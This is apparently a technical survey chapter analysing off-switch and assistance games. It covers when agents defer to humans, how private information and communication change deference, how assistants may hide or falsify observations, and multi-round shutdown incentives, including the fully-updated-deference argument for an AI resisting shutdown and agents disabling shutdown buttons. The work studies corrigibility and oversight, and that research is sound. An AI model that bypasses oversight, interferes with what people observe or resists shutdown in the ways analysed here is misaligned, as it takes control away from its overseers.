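We can see why deference doesn't rise along with the payoff by looking at the states in which the action happens. These states can be arranged in a table with a row for each thing the human might see and a column for each thing the agent might see. In a given column, the action happens in every row if the agent bypasses her, in no row if it switches itself off, and in the rows she allows if it waits. The allowed rows must be the same in every column where the agent waits, because she can't see which column it is.

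An optimal policy pair corresponds to the best set of cells that fits this pattern. When the human learns to tell two rows apart, she can allow one and block the other. When the agent learns to tell two cases apart, one column becomes two. Either change makes new sets of cells available and removes none, so the best payoff can't fall. But the new best set may require the agent to bypass her in a column where it used to wait.

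### Telling the human more

Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the File Deletion Game. The user's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code loses 3/4 on average, so she blocks it. If it is 2, she allows it. The agent's best response is to wait with both types of code, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. An appendix to the paper incorrectly gives 2/3.

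If she sees the full version number, she can allow the code on 1.1 and still block it on 1.0. This policy is right for type B but wrong for type A, which works on 1.0 and fails on 1.1. The agent therefore waits with type B and runs type A without asking. The code now runs everywhere except in the −5 cell, so the expected payoff is 8/6 = 4/3. That is a third higher than before, and the agent waits half as often. This is Proposition 4.9 of the paper.

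The incentive to defer, Δ, shows what has changed for each type of code.

| What the user sees | Δ with type A | Δ with type B |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | +1/3 | +2/3 |
| Full version number | −1/3 | +5/3 |

Her new policy suits type B so well that it is worth adopting even though it makes her a poor judge of type A.

A designer could also give the user the full number and still require the agent to wait every time. The expected payoff would be 7/6, which is 1/6 less than the optimum but more than their earlier payoff of 1. More generally, if the agent always waits, a rational user decides alone, so extra information can't hurt her. The extra digit reduces deference only if the agent can change its policy in response.

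It also matters which facts she learns. The second digit is something the agent doesn't know, while the code type is something it does.

| What the user sees | When the agent should wait | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Makes no difference | 1/2 |
| First digit | Always | 1 |
| Full version number | With type B only | 4/3 |
| Full version number and code type | Always | 5/3 |

A user who sees nothing does best by approving everything, so it doesn't matter whether the agent asks her. In the last row, she sees everything the agent sees, so the agent can leave every decision to her.

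### Telling the agent less

Restricting what the agent knows can backfire in the same way, as an example in Proposition 4.11 shows. An assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is a novice or an expert, and her code has few, some or many bugs, with all six combinations equally likely. She knows her own experience level, and the assistant can see how many bugs there are.

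| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

A novice should always accept the assistant's help, while an expert should accept it only when there are many bugs. The assistant therefore waits if it sees few or some bugs and goes ahead if it sees many. This gives the right result in all six cases, with an expected payoff of 11/6.

Suppose a designer then makes the assistant less perceptive, so that it can't tell "some bugs" from "many bugs". Δ was +1/2 for "some" and −1 for "many", so the average over the two is −1/4. When the assistant sees more than a few bugs, it now goes ahead, because waiting earns 7/4 on average and going ahead earns 2. It waits in a third of cases instead of two-thirds, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

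If the assistant couldn't see the bugs at all, it would always wait, and the payoff would be 3/2. So as the assistant's information shrinks, it waits in two-thirds of cases, then one-third, then all of them, and the payoff falls at every step. A designer who required the original assistant to always wait would also get 3/2, so hiding the bugs from it has no advantage over that rule.

### Waiting as a signal

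Garber and colleagues explain these results partly by treating waiting as a message. The agent always asks when the user sees only the first digit, so being asked tells her nothing about the code. When she sees the full number, being asked tells her that the code is type B. In their view, seeing the full number changes which bit is most useful for the agent to communicate, and the agent has to wait less to send it.

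But an agent-unaware user, who infers nothing from being asked, would follow exactly the same policies. On average, running the code loses 2 on version 1.0 and gains 1/2 on version 1.1, so she blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1. Likewise, accepting help gains a novice programmer 3 on average and loses an expert 1. By Proposition 6.4, both effects still occur when the human is agent-unaware. The table of available cells explains them whether or not the user infers anything from the message, so it is a better guide than those inferences.

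Each proposition shows only that such a game exists. Garber and colleagues don't establish how often similar cases arise in practice, and their examples don't suggest that informing people usually makes agents defer less. The examples do show that an assessor has to solve the game again when what either side sees changes, even if the change looks like an improvement.

### Letting the agent report what it sees

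To study communication, Garber and colleagues add one round of messages. After both players have made their observations and before either acts, they simultaneously send each other one message from a fixed list. Sending a message does not itself change either player's payoff, and the players can agree beforehand on what each message means.

Extra messages can't lower the best payoff, because the players can ignore them. If the agent has at least as many messages as possible observations, it can report everything it sees. The human then knows everything the agent knows, so the agent always waits in at least one optimal policy pair. In the File Deletion Game, two messages are enough. The agent reports "legacy" or "modern", and the user allows the code only if the report matches her system. They earn 2, as much as if both could see everything, compared with 7/4 for the best pair without messages.

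The agent and the user could also get a payoff of 2 if the user reported her version and the agent made the decision. An optimal agent would then never have to wait. Both arrangements give the same payoff, so a designer who cares about keeping the human in control should build the channel from agent to human and leave the decision with her.

Proposition 5.7 states that when communication is partial, giving the agent more messages can make it wait less. The paper's example doesn't quite prove this, but a small change to one payoff fixes it. In the corrected version below, the agent sees A1, A2 or A3, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The human independently gets one of four equally likely observations.

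| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| B2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| B3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| B4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

With only one possible message, the agent can't tell her anything. If it always waits, she allows the action only when she sees B4, because the possible loss of 40 outweighs everything else. They earn 7.5. If the agent bypassed her in A3, they would gain a little from B3 but lose slightly more from B1 and B2, lowering the total to 7.375.

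With two messages, the agent can tell the human whether it has seen A1 or A2, which lets her collect the two payoffs of 20. But it has no separate message for A3. If it reuses the A2 message for A3, she allows the action when she sees B2 or B4, which is worth slightly less than acting every time, so the agent does best to bypass her in A3. With three messages, it can report which observation it has made and go back to always waiting.

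| Number of messages | Best payoff if the agent always waits | Best payoff if it bypasses her in A3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.375 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 9.875 |
| 3 | 10.375 | 9.875 |

The paper's own payoff for A3 and B3 corresponds to +2 in this table. With that payoff and two messages, bypassing her in A3 earns 9.75, the same as always waiting. The paper's proof omits the policy of reusing a message, so it wrongly concludes that bypassing is the only optimum. The proposition itself is still true. Any payoff strictly between +2 and +4 breaks the tie in favour of bypassing while keeping "always wait" best with one message. In the general formula, where A1 and A2 each have probability p, this means replacing 1/(1 − 2p) with, for example, 1.5/(1 − 2p). Garber and colleagues' shorter conference version states the proposition without an example.

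The drop in waiting can be arbitrarily large. If A1 and A2 each have probability 1/100, and their payoffs grow to compensate, every number in the last table stays the same. Adding a second message then takes the agent from always waiting to waiting in 2% of cases. Yet requiring it to wait anyway would reduce the payoff by only 0.125, or about 1.3%. How often an optimal agent waits is therefore a poor measure of how much payoff would be lost by making it wait.

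### Letting the human send fewer messages

Restricting what the human can tell the agent does not always make it wait for her more, even though it would never need to wait if she told it everything she knew. Proposition 5.8 gives an example with 20 equally likely states.

| | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
| Human sees 2 | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
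| Human sees 3 | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Human sees 4 | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Suppose she can send one of two messages, the first if she sees 1 or 2 and the second if she sees 3 or 4. She allows the action if she sees 1 or 3. After the first message, the agent bypasses her if it sees A, waits if it sees X or B, and otherwise switches itself off. After the second, it bypasses her if it sees C, waits if it sees X or D, and otherwise switches itself off. The action then happens in every state where it helps and in none where it harms, so the expected payoff is 26/20 = 1.3.

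Without the message, the agent can't tell the top half of the table from the bottom half. Acting in any of the last four columns would risk losing 30 to gain 1, so the agent waits only if it sees X, and the payoff falls to 1.

| | Waits | Bypasses her | Switches itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can send one of two messages | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| She can't send messages | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |

Losing the message halves the share of cases in which the agent waits, as the proposition claims, but it also stops the agent from bypassing the human. The agent switches itself off in all those cases instead, so less waiting here doesn't mean the human has less control. Garber and colleagues count only how often the agent waits. An assessor should record all three choices, because replacing waiting with self-shutdown only makes the agent less useful, while replacing it with bypassing makes the agent harder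 to stop.

### When extra information hurts the human

More information can't lower the best payoff if the human takes the agent's policy into account. But Proposition 6.3 shows that an agent-unaware human, who ignores that policy, can do worse when she knows more.

The example is the earlier game in which the human sees 1, 2 or 3 and the agent sees A or B. An agent-unaware human allowed the action only after seeing 1, and the pair earned 1/3.

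Now suppose she can't tell 1 from 2. The average value of acting in those two rows is 1/4, so she allows the action in both. The only bad result in those rows is a loss of 3 when the number is 2 and the agent sees B. The agent prevents it by switching itself off when it sees B and waiting only when it sees A, and they earn 1/2. Being able to tell 1 from 2 made her block the action at 2, where the agent could have avoided the loss itself. It also made the agent wait in every case instead of half of them, so here more deference comes with a lower payoff.

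A human who understood the agent's policy would get a payoff of 1/2 with or without the extra detail. Giving the agent more information can't lower the payoff even if the human is unaware of its policy, because her policy doesn't respond to the agent's, so the agent is in effect deciding alone. But an agent that could choose what an unaware human sees would have a reason to make 1 and 2 harder for her to tell apart, because doing so would benefit her.

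### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of incentive in a broader model in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In this model, a human and an assistant share a payoff and may act over many steps, and the assistant's actions can affect what the human sees. The partially observable off-switch game is a special case of it.

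An action *interferes with observations* if the assistant could have taken another action that affected the world and the immediate payoff in the same way but gave the human a more informative observation. Interference differs from deception because it leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain without making her beliefs systematically wrong. She can still assign accurate probabilities to what she can't see.

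If the assistant has no private information, it never needs to interfere. In one example, it tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log she shouldn't run it, so they earn 0. The best assistant turns logging on first, so she sees any error and they earn 1/2 on average.

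Private information can make it optimal for an assistant to interfere with what a human observes, even when the human is rational. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of her system, and it can influence her choice only by removing versions from the list. She gains 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise. If two of the five available versions are compatible, picking at random from the full list works 40% of the time, but she always succeeds if the assistant hides the incompatible ones. Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore involves interference.

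Emmons and colleagues show that whether this contradicts the rule that free information never hurts depends on how one describes the assistant's behaviour. Considered as a single action, removing three entries gives the human less information than leaving them in. But a human who knows the assistant's policy also learns from the shorter list that everything on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal policy pair always avoids interference when the assistant's whole policy is taken into account. The proof resembles the earlier argument about noise. If a policy gives the human less information than she could have had, the assistant can switch to the more informative one and she can ignore the extra information.

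Emmons and colleagues also prove that the assistant never needs to hide anything if it can send the human unlimited free messages. In the package example, it could show the full list and mark the versions that work. This matches the result for the off-switch game, where an agent that can report everything can always wait. The researchers still expect interference to matter for assistants that can send text, because real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

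### Hiding information to learn what someone wants

A second incentive arises when the assistant needs to learn the human's preferences. In this example, she picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant will later choose a computer for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of ordinary processor. Both machines on offer today have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant can disguise one of them as a graphics machine to learn which type she prefers. She loses at most 1 if this leads her to pick the wrong brand today, but a wrong choice later would lose her 10.

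This is harder to defend than filtering a list, because it shows her something false. It interferes even when one considers the assistant's whole policy. She could avoid it by using her choice of brand as a code for her views on graphics processors, but Emmons and colleagues think it implausible that people would do so. They prove that the incentive disappears if both sides can send each other free messages, since the assistant could then ask. They don't assume this because an assistant with many decisions to make would have to ask too often. That is a reason to ask about general preferences once and remember the answers, which wouldn't require showing her anything false.

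### Hiding information from someone who makes mistakes

The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which shows only which setting is better. Her mistakes follow the same rule as in the original off-switch game, with the human error parameter β equal to 1.

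| What she reads | How often she chooses wrongly | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, if the difference is 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Manual, if the difference is 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual, on average | 13.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The manual makes the outcome worse because she sometimes learns from it that little is at stake and then becomes careless. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long document, which is plausible, but their calculation doesn't depend on it.

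The summary's advantage is small, about 0.07, and it reverses for a less reliable person. With β = 2, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Emmons and colleagues, who use β for the inverse quantity, prove that information never hurts a human whose choices are close enough to random. They also prove that for any nonzero level of human error, there is a game in which the assistant should hide something. The result depends on people making more mistakes when they know the stakes are low. If her error rate did not depend on what she read, the summary would have no advantage.

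### How much a helpful assistant should hide

To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game with five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human can see the first quality of every product, and the assistant can see the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the human chooses among the rest by the quality she can see, with some random error. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, treating each second quality it can't see as 0.5.

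The experiments used 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant had no private information, it did worse with each product it hid. As it saw the second quality of more products, it did best by hiding more of them, up to a point. Other trials varied the human's reliability while the assistant could see the second quality of two products. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which meant it made the choice for her. When she was more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew.

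The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly. The table gives the average value of the product she ends up with.

| Products hidden | Careful human, assistant sees nothing | Careful human, assistant sees all five | Random human, assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

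With four products hidden, the human still makes the final choice, but she has only one option. This assistant would look perfectly deferential if we measured only how often it waits for her. A test of deference therefore has to check both whether the agent asked and what the human could see when she decided.

Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are hiding something and let users override that decision. In the middle column, however, a user who only restored the full list would fall from 1.42 back to 1.33, because she would lose what the assistant knows about the products. If the assistant instead showed her all five products with its ratings, a careful user would pick the best one every time and get about 1.48.

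## Extending the analysis to several decision rounds

The games so far end after one decision, but most agents make many decisions in a row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer interactions to future work. Further rounds change the agent's incentive to defer because it learns from the human's earlier answers, it can lose the payoffs of later rounds if she switches it off, and its early actions can weaken her control later.

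### What one answer teaches the agent

In the earlier example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human errs one time in ten. Suppose the agent now faces this choice twice, the action is worth the same both times, and her errors in the two rounds are independent.

In round one, the agent should defer because Δ is +3. The human allows the action with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and 0.04 of that comes from harmful actions she allows by mistake. If she allows the action, the probability that it is harmful is 0.04/0.58, or about 0.07. This is below her error rate of 0.1, so the agent bypasses her in round two.

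| | Before any answer | After a go-ahead | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| Bypassing earns | 2 | 8.62 | −7.14 |
| Deferring earns | 5 | 8.31 | 0.43 |
| Δ | +3 | −0.31 | +0.43 |

The last column assumes that a refusal blocks the action only once, so the agent can propose it again.

A more reliable human would not change the pattern, as long as she sometimes errs. If the stakes are equal and the agent initially favors acting, a single go-ahead is enough to make it bypass her in the next round. A refusal in round two would only cancel the earlier go-ahead and return the agent to its initial belief, under which it would act anyway. Her second answer can't change which action the agent thinks is best, so letting her decide can only lower its expected payoff.

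If the agent bypasses her in round two, the expected payoff rises by 0.18, and she shares that gain. But she can no longer catch her own mistake, so the probability that she wrongly allows a harmful action and it then runs a second time rises from 0.4% to 4%.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The agent doesn't see how the first action turned out. If it does, it knows what the action is worth and has no reason to ask again.
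- Her errors are independent. If she would repeat the same mistake, her second answer always matches her first, and Δ after a go-ahead is 0.
- She is no more reliable in round two. If seeing the first result brings her error rate below 6.9%, the agent keeps deferring.
- The action is worth the same in both rounds. If the two values are unrelated, the first answer teaches the agent nothing about the second action, and Δ is +3 again.

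Milli and colleagues simulated a similar decline over many rounds. Their robot chose among ten actions in each round and learned its owner's preferences from her orders, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. A less rational owner's orders were noisier evidence, so the robot's advantage over a fully obedient robot grew more slowly, although it ended up larger. The analysis assumes that the owner's preferences never change and that the robot's actions don't affect the next round's situation.

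### When shutdown ends later work

In the two-round example, the agent loses nothing in round two by deferring in round one. That changes if pressing the switch permanently ends the agent's work and the agent has other valuable work to do. If that later work is worth V, bypassing the human earns 2 + V, while deferring earns 5 + 0.58V because she presses the switch 42% of the time. The agent therefore bypasses her if V is more than 3/0.42, or about 7.1.

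With V = 8, a justified press prevents a net loss of only 2, because the harmful action would lose 10 but the later work would gain 8. A mistaken press loses 18. The agent would still defer to a human who never erred, because deferring would earn 10.8 and bypassing her would earn 10. Later work therefore undermines deference here by increasing the loss from human mistakes. A designer can avoid this by making the switch cancel one action or pause the agent, so that pressing it no longer forfeits V and Δ returns to +3.

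With several rounds, an agent can also act before anyone tries to use the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid. The agent must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent first detours to press the button. If the designer instead rewards accepting requests, the agent loops back over the tile to trigger one.

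In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent blocks or provokes a button press unless its two scores are equal. As Thorstad recounts, Thornley proved this more generally for agents that act over many steps and can influence the button. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent, don't depend on which options are available, and attach no value to manipulating the button as such. It doesn't rule out deference in the off-switch game, where the agent can prefer to leave the human free to press the button because she mostly presses it when the action is harmful.

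### The problem of fully updated deference

An agent that expects to learn enough to decide for itself may have a reason to resist shutdown from the start. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the website Arbital, raises this as an objection to making an AI uncertain about its own goal. That uncertainty was meant to lead the AI to accept shutdown if it believed that people knew more about its goal than it did and would serve that goal better with the AI switched off.

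Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, so it concludes that blue paperclips were wrong. Picking one of the other two would give it a 50% chance of being right, and making half of each would achieve half the possible value. If people left to themselves would achieve 60% of what the AI could achieve if it knew the right answer, being switched off looks like its best option.

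But the AI could refuse to be switched off, find out which product people want, and make only that. If finding out uses up 5% of the value, this option yields the remaining 95%. An AI that expects to find out what people want therefore has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their model. In the ±10 example, suppose the agent could disable the switch and run a test that reveals what the action is worth. That would earn 6, compared with 5 from deferring to the human. If the test can also be wrong, the agent prefers it whenever the test errs less often than the human does.

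The Arbital article considers three repairs and finds a problem with each:

- The designer could make the AI believe that it can't learn its goal by watching people. But it defers only if it thinks that what people do reflects the right goal, and in that case watching them is informative.
- People's behaviour could be ambiguous, so that it fits all the remaining candidate goals. But then people must be serving all of those goals reasonably well, and a capable AI could probably serve them all better.
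- The uncertainty could be impossible to resolve. But then the AI would average over the possibilities and behave as if it had one fixed goal.

In the ±10 example, bypassing the human after a go-ahead also benefits her on average, because the agent is learning about her real payoff. The Arbital argument is most worrying when the agent's learning leads it to something other than that payoff. The AI in the paperclip example can learn which of three products people prefer, but no evidence could lead it to conclude that they want none of them.

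### Replies to the argument

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange on this point between Stuart Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell objected that the paperclip AI gives zero probability to everything people really want, a mistake a sensible designer would avoid. He argued that an AI that starts with a broad range of possible human goals would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Even if that range omitted the true goal but included one that delivered 99.9% of its value, he thought people would probably be far better off than without the AI's help.

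Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects its best guess at that point to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to write. Even with a perfect rule, the AI wouldn't let anyone switch it off, though nobody would need to.

Russell also pointed out that "keep observing" is itself an action the AI can propose. If observing might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, an uncertain AI has a reason to ask first. If observing is certain to be harmless, he saw no problem with it. This reply works if the AI judges harm roughly as people do. A person may want to stop an AI while it is only observing, to prevent what it will do later, and an AI with the wrong goal wouldn't count those later actions as harm.

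The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. Milli and colleagues provide some support for Russell's preference for broad models. A robot whose model lacked some of the features its owner cared about obeyed less than it should have, while one whose model had irrelevant extra features obeyed more. This makes a broad model a good precaution, but it may still leave out something people want.

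Another reply is that an agent may never finish learning, because people and their circumstances change. Hudson lists changes in the desired goal among the main reasons for updating an agent, and says that information from the AI itself sometimes prompts these changes.

In the two-round example, suppose the action's value is redrawn between rounds with probability s. After a go-ahead, the probability of harm in round two is then 0.069(1 − s) + 0.4s. If s is more than about 9.4%, this exceeds the human's 10% error rate, so the agent still defers in round two. In a longer game, the agent asks in every round, however many times she has said yes, only if s is above about 23%.

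This uncertainty returns after each answer, but her next answer can reduce it. It therefore differs from uncertainty that nothing can resolve, and the third Arbital objection doesn't apply. However, the agent will keep deferring only if it can't track the changes more accurately in some other way, such as by reading her messages. The changes also don't help if the agent's model entirely omits what she wants.

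### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati study repeated deference. A trained agent's fixed policy proposes an action at every step, and a thin control layer determines whether the action needs checking. The agent's side of this layer chooses to *play*, which runs the proposed action, or to *ask*. The human simultaneously chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*.

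| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | Proposed action runs | Proposed action runs |
| Agent asks | Proposed action runs | Human may keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The human can't override an agent that plays rather than asks. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to study the agent's incentive to ask separately from any outside enforcement. After each step the situation changes, and both players choose again. Both see the current state, and their policies depend only on it.

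The original off-switch game is a special case of the Oversight Game with a single decision, where the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the agent down. Playing corresponds to bypassing her, and asking corresponds to deferring. This reproduces only two of the agent's three original moves, because the agent can't switch itself off. It also leaves out the human's private knowledge of U, which made deferring worthwhile in the original. In the Oversight Game, the agent asks because asking earns it more reward.

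### What the two theorems guarantee

Each player tries to maximise their *value*, the expected total of their rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The first theorem requires the game to be a *Markov potential game*, in which one shared function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. Each player's value is then the potential plus a remainder that can depend on the other player's policy but not on their own.

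The theorem also requires the *ask-burden assumption* that the human's remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. This means that being asked does not benefit her in any way that the potential leaves out.

Under these two conditions, if playing in some state is at least as good for the agent as asking, it is at least as good for the human too. This is because the agent's remainder doesn't depend on its own policy, so any gain it makes is a gain in the potential. The human receives the same gain, plus a change in her remainder, which can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

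The result follows largely from its conditions. If the players have identical rewards, whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati also offer a case with different rewards, in which overseeing always means shutdown and each question reduces the human's reward by c. Even there, the two players must value the action equally, as the case of a single decision shows. Suppose the action is worth A to the agent and H to the human. Moving once around the four cells of the payoff table and adding up the gains of whichever player moves gives A − H, and in a potential game that sum must be zero. The players' rewards then differ only in c, which the agent ignores, so it may ask too often but never too rarely.

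The ask-burden assumption also excludes some ordinary preferences, such as those of the user in the File Deletion Game who dislikes having code run without her permission. If the agent gains 1 by not asking, and she loses 1.5 from not being asked, she is worse off by 0.5.

Games that only roughly meet the conditions have weaker guarantees. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to playing, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 200, which is too high to be reassuring in a game where the largest loss from a single mistake is 50.

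The second theorem assumes a shared reward with a large penalty if an unsafe action runs and small penalties whenever the agent asks or the human oversees. If at least one pair of policies is completely safe, then in the safe pair with the least oversight, neither player can reduce oversight further by changing policy alone while keeping the pair safe. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the rewards of safe pairs differ only in the penalties for asking and overseeing.

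Neither theorem shows that two learners will find the safe pair. Suppose the proposed action is unsafe, the agent plays and the human trusts. If only the agent switches to asking, the action still runs, and asking lowers both their payoffs. If only the human switches to overseeing, the oversight has no effect except to lower both their payoffs. Never asking and never overseeing is therefore also a stable pair, and learning that is guaranteed to end in some stable pair could end there.

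### The gridworld experiment

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10 × 12 grid called Lavaland. They trained an agent to walk to a goal along dirt paths, froze its policy, and then placed lava in three spots on those paths, all of which the agent walks through if it follows the frozen policy. The simulated human can recognise danger but doesn't know the way to the goal, so when she oversees, the agent makes a random move that avoids lava.

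Entering lava reduces both players' reward by 50, while asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. The players learned separately over 5,000 training iterations. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within the first 2,500, and the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The agent still reached the goal.

In a second version, only the agent received a penalty for asking, 0.05 per question, and only the human received a penalty for overseeing, 0.5. They again avoided all the lava. The agent asked in about 40% of steps, and the human oversaw in about 32%.

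The agent in this experiment can avoid lava only by using the safety check, because playing always runs the frozen policy's move. The results therefore show that two learners can coordinate their use of that check, but not whether an agent that could choose a safe route by itself would still ask.

### The tool-use experiment

The larger experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants work with emulated tools such as email and payment services. Overman and Bayati had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a short game with about ten states, of which around two were risky. In one scenario, a user wants a smart lock to admit everyone invited to a party that evening. The risky steps are working out who was invited and deciding when their access should end.

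At a risky step, acting without oversight usually incurs a penalty of 18 to 50. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 3 at every step, and completing the task earns 30. Always checking and never checking are therefore both poor strategies. The table gives the expected rewards for the smart lock.

| Strategy | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Never ask or oversee | −32 |
| Ask and oversee at every step | about −18 |
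| Ask and oversee only at the two risky steps | about +11 to +13 |

The paper gives +21 for the last strategy, but that figure includes only half the penalty for the checks and leaves out the 30% chance that the first check halts the task. Correcting it does not change the ranking of the strategies.

Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B, a language model with 30.5 billion parameters. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned the two copies separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. Over ten training runs, the average test reward rose from about −20 to +8.4.

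| After training | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Training mainly changed behavior at the safe steps, where both rates started at 40% to 50%. At the risky steps, both rates were already about 85% before training. That high starting point matters because of the stable pair in which neither model checks anything. At the smart lock's first risky step, asking carries a penalty of 3 but avoids an expected penalty of 0.8 × 40 = 32 if the other side oversees. Asking is therefore worthwhile in that step only if the other side oversees more than about 9% of the time. Two models that began below that level could have learned to stop checking.

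The experiment is also easier than real oversight in some respects. The description of a risky step often includes a note about what is missing, such as an end time. Training scored each choice by the reward in that step alone, so the models didn't have to learn how an early choice affects later ones. A language model is also likely to be more consistent than a tired person. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

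Both models also received the same task, description of the current step and recent history. Neither had private information, so the high rate of asking at risky steps may not carry over to cases like the File Deletion Game.

### A multi-round game with private information

Aran Nayebi defines a game with both several rounds and private information in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The *multi-step partially observable off-switch game* repeats the one-round game for a fixed number of rounds, with new private observations each time and these changes:

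- The agent can choose among several actions, including creating new agents, and may send the human a message in each round.
- When an action goes ahead, both players receive its payoff and the hidden state changes. The state covers the world and any agents that the agent has created.
- If either player chooses shutdown, the agent stays off, and both receive the shutdown payoff in every remaining round.

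Both players maximise the total payoff, with later rounds discounted.

The formal definition needs a small correction because it lets each player's policy depend on the full history, including the hidden states and the other player's observations, but not on the player's own current observation. For the information to be private, each policy should depend only on what that player has observed so far, including the other player's visible moves and messages.

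Nayebi also adds a *control meter*, L, to represent a gradual loss of oversight. It runs from 0, when the human has full control, to 1, when she has none. After each action a, it changes according to

L(next) = min(1, L + η(a) + noise),

where η(a) is a risk score that the designer assigns to the action. An action with a score of 0.02 hardly matters once, but 50 of them take the meter from 0 to 1 if there is no noise. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility for this game forbids any move that would raise the expected value of L more than doing nothing would.

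The human's press works even at L = 1, so the meter records a loss of control without causing one. Nayebi suggests multiplying the payoff of shutdown by 1 − L, so that a late shutdown is worth less. But if shutdown is worth 0, as in the original game, its payoff stays at 0 for every value of L.

An analyst could instead assume that a press works only with probability 1 − L. In the ±10 example, deferring would then earn 5 − 3L and bypassing would still earn 2, so Δ would be 3(1 − L). If each question also reduced the payoff by 1, the agent would stop asking once L rose above 2/3. If L grew by 0.02 per round, that would take 34 rounds, even with no change in the human's judgement or the agent's beliefs.

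### Combining private information with several rounds

Nayebi proves guarantees for an agent with a specially designed objective. The guarantees don't cover an agent that simply maximises the common payoff, and the File Deletion Game suggests that such an agent can behave very differently in this game than in the ±10 example.

Suppose the user and the agent play the File Deletion Game twice with the same code and the same system version. Blocking the code affects only one round, and the agent doesn't see whether the code worked. In round one they can earn at most 7/4, which requires the agent to run legacy code immediately and wait when the code is modern. In round two they can earn at most 2, by running the code only when it matches the system.

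They can achieve both. If the code is modern, the user's answer in round one tells the agent which version she has, so it no longer needs to ask. If the code is legacy, the agent hasn't learned her version, but she can tell the code is legacy because it ran without her permission. After bypassing her in round one, the agent should therefore wait and let her decide in round two, which is the reverse of what happened in the ±10 example.

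This depends on the user drawing the inference. An agent-unaware user would again make the wrong decision about legacy code on both versions. The agent would then run legacy code without asking in both rounds, and the two would earn a total of 7/2 instead of 15/4.

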